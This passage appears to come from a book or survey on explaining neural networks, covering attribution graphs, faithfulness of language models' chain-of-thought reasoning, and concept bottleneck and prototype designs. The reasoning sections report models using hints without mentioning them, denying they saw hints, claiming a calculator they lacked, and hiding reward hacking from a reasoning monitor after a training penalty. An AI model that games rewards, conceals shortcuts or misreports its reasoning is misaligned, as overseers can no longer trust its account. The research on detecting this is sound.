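JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷₗ and yₗ, added up over all layers, plus the penalty

λ Σ tanh(c × dᵢ × aᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the size of everything that feature i writes, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features.

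The researchers applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their largest transcoder had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active on each token.

To study a particular prompt, they replaced the neurons with the transcoder and added back whatever it got wrong as *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. They also copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. With these corrections, the new model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It would do so even with a poor transcoder, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

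With attention fixed, the direct effect of feature s on a later feature t is aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection between them. The effects that reach a feature add up to its total input, as in a linear model. An *attribution graph* maps these effects from the words of the prompt to the next token of the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes those with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

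### Switching features off and on

A graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested such hypotheses by changing features in the original model. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

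When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer. If the model had merely memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", replacing the Texas features would not have produced California's capital.

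Before the model wrote the second line of a couplet, features for possible final words were sometimes already active. To test whether the model plans its rhymes, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems. The new line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

These tests are coarser than the graphs. The researchers usually changed several features at once, often by more than it would take to switch them off, and tried different layers until they found the one with the largest effect. Their method guaranteed that some effects on nearby features would agree with the graph, so they gave more weight to changes in the model's answer.

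### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is the clearest case, because researchers can test a feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums and recorded when each feature was active.

To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the answer and works out its last digit at the same time. The researchers chose the labels below.

| Step | Size of the answer | Last digit |
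|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | "something near 57" | "ends in 6", "ends in 9" |
| Combine them | "near 36 plus near 60" | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Describe the sum | "near 92" | "ends in 5" |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Late in the network, a feature for sums ending in 95 combines the two results, and the model outputs 95. The full graph also contains a path of intermediate precision. No part of the graph carries a 1 from the units to the tens, although the model describes doing so when asked.

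The features in the middle row work like entries in a memorised addition table. The network needs them because a feature that reads the two numbers directly can't respond to every pair that adds up to 5 and to no other pairs. Its total input is a weighted sum, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both above the feature's threshold, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature also responds to a pair that adds up to 4 or 6.

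To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of each group of features in turn. Reversing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which is what it would get by keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The experiment confirms that the two paths are largely separate, but the account is not exact enough to predict every wrong answer.

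Other tests affected the paths as expected. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the two numbers weakened the estimate but didn't change the last digit. Reversing the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" features spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, which is consistent with the model still having the estimate but losing the last digit.

The same table entry is active in texts that contain no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced its feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model wrote 1998. The circuit is therefore used for more than one sum, although nobody has shown how a citation triggers the addition.

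### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the explanation covers only a small part of what the model did.

Some of the rest is missing because the transcoder is inaccurate. Its reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 21.7% across the layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons in a smaller, 18-layer model without adding back the errors, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the test cases, from which they had excluded easy predictions. Errors can also hide an entire explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where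 the refusal came from.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a different gap. The graph shows what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why. One prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model chose B. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on the text of option B, which explains how the model produced the letter but not how it selected 1945. The researchers found many prompts for which this problem made their graphs "essentially useless".

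A graph can also be too simple. When the 18-layer model completed an analogy about Copenhagen, a version of the method with a separate transcoder for each layer found a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the original model builds up the answer over several layers. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original and the substitute model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later and diverged more with each further layer.

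Other groups can now look for such problems in models whose weights are public. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe several independent versions of the method, including a free library that works with small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

### Features in practical tasks

If a sparse autoencoder finds the concepts a network uses, those concepts should be useful for something. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect prompts that ask for help with something harmful.

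They compared two kinds of detector on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model. One was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer, with weights learned from labelled prompts. The other used only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources, including new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training). They expected the autoencoder detector to do better on the test prompts, because a detector with a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

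The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, on a scale where 1 means every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. No single feature could separate even the training prompts well. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This is partly because the autoencoder had lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the originals. Another possible reason is that harmful intent is a loose mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single entry for it.

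The features did expose a mistake in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two groups, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues fixed this before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

They decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because other groups had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple alternatives could match the autoencoders even at tasks that seemed to suit them, such as spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data. But *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that detectors based on autoencoder features beat detectors based on raw activations when little computing power was available at the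 time of use. Google DeepMind has also continued to publish such tools. Its Gemma Scope 2, listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, is a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models.

Neurons, which need no extra dictionary, have a similar record. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, they usually did worse than trained classifiers at finding harmful text. This is a disadvantage only for someone who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. Nobody at Google DeepMind had thought to label prompts by whether they contained a question, so a trained probe could have relied on question marks without anyone noticing.

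### Features from random networks

A feature's label can also be accurate without showing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied to sparse autoencoders the kind of test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned weights with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on the activations of both the original and the random models. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time.

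To score the features, the researchers sampled 100 from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each one. The language model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. Scores for random networks were often close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

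The control helps explain the result because even a random network turns the same word into the same numbers each time. Some directions in its activations therefore respond to particular words. An autoencoder can find these directions, and a description such as "the word 'the'" will be accurate even though training did not produce the direction it describes.

High scores therefore can't establish that an autoencoder has found learned concepts. But the features from trained networks aren't necessarily spurious. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, but not in random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The experiment also doesn't undermine the addition circuit, because the evidence for it comes from changing features and observing different answers,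 and a random network can't add.

Another kind of baseline uses a trained network but leaves part of the autoencoder random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose random starting values were wholly or partly frozen, using models from Google and Meta. The fully trained versions were significantly better at rebuilding the activations in all 30 comparisons, at detecting concepts with a single feature in 21, and at changing the model's behaviour in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the tests may have missed some real differences, but the results support a warning in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that accurate reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

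### Reading activations as words

Some work from 2026 avoids the labelling problem by translating activations into words directly. In July, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer l, they measured how a small change in the residual stream, h, would affect the final layer at the same token and later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

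Jₗ = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l)

To read an activation, they multiply it by Jₗ and then apply the model's usual last step, which converts the final layer's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts matters because it separates this general tendency from the activation's effect in one context.

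In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model simply counted to five. Meanwhile, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer, as well as words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

The researchers also tested whether these representations affect what the model does. When the representations were suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning when it could not write out the steps. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding representations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

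The lens can't read most of the model's features, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic version can read only concepts that correspond to a single token. The lens also produces a list of words without showing how the model got from one to the next, so it is a quick way to find intermediate results but not a replacement for tracing a circuit.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) generate explanations of activations in ordinary language. These are easier to read than a list of features or single words, but they need testing as much as a graph does.

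### Circuits and rule paths

Q's path through the loan tree is "income above 37.5 and debt at most 32.5". It includes everything the tree did with Q's application, and it guarantees the same answer for anyone else who meets both conditions. An attribution graph gives no such guarantee for other prompts, and making it easier to read makes it less complete. Ameisen and colleagues cut the graph for one made-up acronym to several sizes and scored each version on how much of the input to its important nodes it accounted for, where 1 means all of it.

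| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The 55-node version is the default. Each graph, even the largest, explains only one token. When the method works, a trained reader usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture, so reading a graph for every token in a 300-token answer would take 300 to 600 hours. Most people would ask about only a few of those tokens, but even one graph is much larger than most paths through a small decision tree.

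A path through a decision tree is described using the names of the inputs, which were fixed before the model was trained. Researchers label the features in a circuit after training, and they can get the labels wrong. Working only from sample texts, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5". When they checked it against all 10,000 sums, they found that it meant "ends in 6 plus ends in 9".

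Researchers also decide which features to group together. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" in a simplified graph would therefore be a group of features that a person had put together. They tried to automate this grouping, but no method worked well enough for all their cases. They expect labelling to be much harder for features involved in refusing requests, which may differ by dozens of fine gradations and can't be checked against anything like the 10,000 sums.

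## The reasons language models state in words

Naming the features in one circuit can take researchers hours. Asking a language model for its reasons is much quicker. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Both kinds of text are easy to read and require no access to the weights, but either can be unfaithful.

### Before and after the answer

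Suppose the bank asks a language model whether to lend to Q. The model writes one token at a time and computes each from all the tokens before it, including those it has written. If it writes "Q's income exceeds Q's debt by only 16" and then "refuse", the statement about income is part of the input from which it computes "refuse". If it writes "refuse" first and the bank then asks why, the explanation comes too late to affect the decision. "Refuse" is then part of the input to the explanation, so the model can produce a reason that fits the refusal whatever led to it.

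When a model explains an earlier answer, it has some access to the computation behind that answer, because its attention layers can still draw on what it computed at earlier tokens. Anthropic tested this access by inserting the activity pattern for a concept such as "bread" during an unrelated task, then asking the model whether anything seemed unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 appeared to notice about one time in five, according to IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*. In its work on the Jacobian lens, Anthropic compares a small set of Claude's internal patterns to the thoughts that people can describe. If the comparison holds, most of the computation behind an answer may be inaccessible to any later explanation.

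Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer, but the model may also settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models for this in 2023. They cut the written reasoning short, paraphrased it or added mistakes to it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on the part they had altered. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and much less in others.

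### Carrying the one

When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the circuit traced inside the model estimated the size of the answer and found its last digit separately. Training did not require the model's explanation to match its method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method of doing it.

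The account is convincing because carrying the one is a correct way to add these numbers. The graph is incomplete, so we can't rule out that the model carries the one somewhere. But the account leaves out both paths that the experiments found.

Reasoning written before the answer can be just as misleading. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, although it could not calculate that cosine directly. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, so it had worked backwards from the user's answer.

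The 0.8 helped produce the final answer, since the model multiplied it by 5, but it was not the reason for the answer, which came from the user. When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph showed the model finding the square root of 64. When the researchers varied the user's suggestion, the cosine reasoning changed to match it each time, while the square root stayed the same.

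### Hints that change the answer

Varying a suggestion requires no access to the inside of a model, and most tests of faithfulness now work this way:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

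Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, before companies trained models to reason at length. According to Young, they either attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested options, and their explanations did not mention the attribution or the pattern.

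In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two *reasoning models*, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. They added hints to questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. There were six types of hint: someone else's opinion, a claim that the model had already given a certain answer, a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata, a glimpse of what an automatic grader expected, and an answer obtained without authorisation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space alone does not explain the omissions.

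These rates were low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models used a hint but denied seeing it, writing "I don't see any hints in this question".

### Twelve models and two ways of counting

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and hints of the same six types. The hints changed the model's answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs with a hint. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not explain the differences. QwQ and OLMo-3.1 each have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3%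 and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young thinks this is partly because his hints were more explicit, and partly because the model may have been updated and the two studies counted mentions differently. The counting method greatly affects the rate. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. He also used a second procedure that counted any matching keyword as a mention and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

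| Hint | Mentioned, according to Claude | Mentioned, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a private database | 79.4% | 88.4% |

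The professor's opinion has the highest rate by one count and the second-lowest by the other. Reasoning that names the professor and then gives unrelated arguments for the same answer would pass the keyword test, but a strict judge could fail it. A percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little without knowing the exact question the judge answered.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. Hint-related keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt told them to select exactly one option, and a short answer has little room for reasons. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually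 not learn about the hint.

### A penalty on written reasoning

If written reasoning reveals bad behaviour, a developer might be tempted to penalise the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google did so by accident in one training run. The penalty was meant to discourage *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task, but it also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

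Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model did not take fewer of them. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), including a 26% rise in signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves. If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently, it would have taken about 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to features associated with shortcuts, not confirmed cases. But a monitor that only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

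Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the fall. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Models can also learn to use shortcuts without mentioning them when there is no such penalty. Young reports that Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that led them to exploit hints for reward, and the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Some models can control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring such control did not yet exist.

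### Reasoning that leaves things out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network's computation is spread over many numbers, so any short description of it must leave something out. If a model accepts Q after reading that a manager favours the loan, and writes only about Q's income, the income may still have influenced the decision.

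They tested three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. By the hint test, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to the reasoning that had failed. One replaced all the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It did in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. The other trained the model to forget a single step and checked whether its answer changed. For the smallest model, at least half of the reasoning texts they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

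Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly, on the theory that a model which merely leaves things out will mention the hint sooner or later. With n samples that follow the hint, of which c mention it, the chance that a random selection of k samples contains at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it came close to 90% with 16 samples. That sounds reassuring, but a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would reach about the same figure, and a user normally reads one explanation and not 16. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference, so incompleteness is a less convincing defence there.

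Their last experiment measured how much of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the written reasoning. Some of it did, even when the text never mentioned the hint, so the reasoning helped determine the answer. That does not make the text a good explanation. It has the same defect as the cosine of 0.8, because the manager's remark may have determined which facts about Q the model wrote down.

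### Tasks that require written steps

Hints are also unusually easy to hide, because a model can copy a suggested letter without any written reasoning. Harder problems may depend much more on the text. A language model computes each token with a fixed number of layers, which may be too few for a problem with many successive steps. The model then has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If it regularly solves such problems with written reasoning and fails without it, the text must contain something the solution needs.

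A difficult task does not guarantee that a model will write out its real reasoning. When a cosine was too hard for Claude to compute, it wrote invented steps. Text that helps a model reason also does not have to be readable to people. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt, who showed that models can encode reasoning in text in ways that people would not notice.

Someone watching for misconduct can accept a weaker standard than faithfulness. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which suggested in the post's title that a chain of thought "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'". Young says this requires only that the text correlate with the behaviour of interest. After the accidental penalty, Google's model still gave some sign of 63.6% of its shortcuts, so its reasoning is worth monitoring but not safe to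 rely on alone.

The evidence supports using models' stated reasons to catch misconduct more than to explain ordinary decisions. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The models he tested himself mentioned stolen answers more than twice as often as answers they had supposedly given earlier. Ordinary influences, such as an earlier opinion in the file, are more likely to affect a refused borrower than stolen answers are.

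### Stated reasons and rule paths

Q's path through the loan tree always matches the computation, because it consists of the tests the tree applied and their results. MYCIN's replies to WHY and HOW came from a similar record. A language model has no such record to print, so it generates the reason as more text, which can be false even if the answer is right.

If the model writes that it accepted Q because Q's debt was below 30, the bank can submit the same application with a debt of 35 and see whether the answer changes. Such a test can refute the stated reason. If the model passes, the result supports the reason only for applications like those the bank tried, whereas the tree's path is guaranteed to be the reason for its answer.

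A stated reason can include knowledge that a rule lacks. A language model asked about MYCIN's tetracycline rule may well mention that the drug can damage children's teeth. That would help a medical student, but it would not show that the model's own advice depended on this fact.

Lyu and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method that Young summarises. A language model translates a question into a program, for example in Python, and running the program produces the answer. The program explains the answer as faithfully as a rule path does. But it does not explain why the model wrote that program, and the method does not work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code.

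## Building networks that are easier to explain

Developers can also constrain a network before or during training so that part of its computation can serve as the reason for an answer. In some designs, the network still turns pixels or words into concepts by an opaque process, but people can follow how it combines those concepts into an answer. Other designs constrain every step from input to answer, but so far they suit tables of data or very small language models.

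### Predicting named concepts first

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a list of named concepts and computes its answer from those alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept, then trained each neuron to match people's labels for that concept in the training images. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

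The model has two parts. The first turns an image into concept scores, and the second turns the scores into an answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train them:

- **Independent**: the second part learns from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential**: the second part learns from the scores that the finished first part produces.
- **Joint**: both parts learn together, to minimise (error in the answer) + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts).

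| Training | Error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by between two and seven percentage points. It also lets a user correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur score and the model will recompute the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this with the true labels, correcting two concepts cut the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

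A linear probe for the same concepts, applied to the ordinary bird network after training, got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

The bird model uses a weighted sum to predict species from concepts. The knee model uses a small three-layer network to predict a grade from concepts, so even this last step is not fully transparent, although a user can test it by changing any of the ten named inputs. The step from pixels to concepts is as opaque as in any other image network, so a doctor can learn that the model based a grade on a bone spur, but not why it detected one.

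### What else the concept scores contain

A concept score can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose a bank's network reads applicants' letters and scores each applicant for "stable job", with any score above 0.5 counting as yes. Training could lead it to give people with stable jobs 0.9 if their debt is low and 0.8 if it is high. The second part of the model could then use this difference to base its decision on debt, and the bank would wrongly attribute the decision to employment.

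Researchers call this *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, and Y is the right answer. I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

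*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) credits Margeloiu and colleagues with finding leakage in jointly trained models in 2021, and Mahinpei and colleagues with finding it later in sequential ones. In both schemes the second part learns from the model's scores, so it can learn to use the decimals. Independent training prevents this because the second part is trained only on the true labels. This account fits an earlier result from Koh and colleagues. When they trained a joint knee model with a very small λ, replacing its concept scores with the true values made its grades slightly worse.

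Another problem, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes, is that all training photographs of a bird species have the same concept labels. A network could therefore recognise the species first and then produce the attributes that go with it, including the colour of a wing hidden behind a branch, even though the explanation presents the species as inferred from the attributes.

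*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed scores for both kinds of leakage, based on the extra information in the predicted concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed two such scores for four designs, with one training run per design.

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
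| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM scores best, with almost no leakage, only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts therefore don't explain the answer. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the answer depends on the concepts.

Another test retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so the labels contain no information about the image or the answer. If the model still classifies well, it must be getting information about the image in some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and another that replaces the model's scores with true concept values. The paper found strong leakage in an earlier design, LF-CBM, and no sign of leakage in the new design it proposes.

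Preventing leakage can make a model less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. The ten knee features work well partly because radiologists use them to define the grade, and most tasks have no such list. A developer can add a *side channel*, which passes information from the image to the answer without going through the concepts. But Koh and colleagues point out that users then can't test a single concept in isolation, because the side channel may carry the same information.

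### Comparing parts of images

Prototype networks explain an answer by pointing to parts of past images, so they resemble nearest-neighbour models. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It classifies a photograph of a bird in three steps:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a grid of learned representations, one for each patch.
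2. The model compares every patch with a set of prototypes, typically ten per species, and keeps the best match for each.
3. A weighted sum of these similarities gives each species a score.

If d is the distance between a patch and a prototype, their similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant. A d² of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a d² of 1 gives about 0.7. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training image of the same species, so that users can look at it. The explanation might be that this bird's head resembles the head of a certain training bird. In the original tests on birds, the prototypes cost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

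The weighted sum is easy to follow, but the distance has the same weakness as in Deep k-NN, because it compares the outputs of unnamed neurons. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed how this can mislead people. They altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, and a prototype showing a bird's head then matched a bird's belly. In another experiment, barely visible JPEG compression changed the similarity scores. A user shown two matching heads would assume that the model had matched their shape or colour, when compression might have contributed to the score.

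Nauta and colleagues have worked on two remedies. One measures how much each prototype's similarity depends on properties such as colour, texture and shape, and adds this to the explanation. The other, a 2023 design called PIP-Net, trains the network to find the same prototypes in two altered copies of an image. This brings the model's measure of similarity closer to a person's, but only for the kinds of alteration the developers included.

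### Language models with a concept layer

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) applies the same approach at a much larger scale, to a language model with eight billion parameters. Near its output, the model splits its internal representation into three parts. One contains about 33,000 concepts that the developers named and supervised, another contains about 100,000 that the model found during training, and a residual holds everything else. The score for each possible token is a sum of contributions from these parts, so a user can see how much each concept contributed and can strengthen or weaken concepts.

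Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens. It did better on average than LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two models of similar size, although it used less computation. A model of this size can therefore still perform reasonably well with a concept layer. But both of the other models date from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance a leading model would lose with such a layer.

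On text held back from training, the concepts supplied over 84% of the contributions to the token scores, and removing the residual had little effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes the discovered concepts, which make up about three-quarters of the total and need labels after training, like the features of a sparse autoencoder. So the figure does not show how much of an answer depends on concepts that people chose.

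Each concept's contribution is part of the sum that produces the token scores. A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, therefore can't be entirely right when it objects that a model trained to match labelled concepts could look interpretable even if those concepts had no effect on its decisions. Leakage is a more serious concern, because a score labelled "clinical tone" could also contain information about the next word, and the sum would still be exact. Guide Labs reports that the model detects its known concepts well (0.962 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but accurate detection does not rule out extra information in the scores. The layers that compute the concepts are still an ordinary opaque network.

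### One curve for each input

A *neural additive model* restricts the whole path from input to answer. Agarwal and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020, gave every input its own small network and added up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each of these small networks takes a single number and returns a single number, so a developer can plot its output for every possible input. The curve completely describes what the network does, so nobody needs to interpret the neurons inside it.

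The loan network with two hidden neurons shows how much this can simplify an explanation. It accepts applicants whose income exceeds their debt by more than 20 and whose debt is below 25. An additive model can make the same decisions with two curves. The income curve equals income. The debt curve is minus the debt up to 25, then drops to −1,000. The model accepts anyone whose total is above 20. Q gets 40 for income and −24 for debt, a total of 16, so the model refuses Q, and a reader can see why on the charts.

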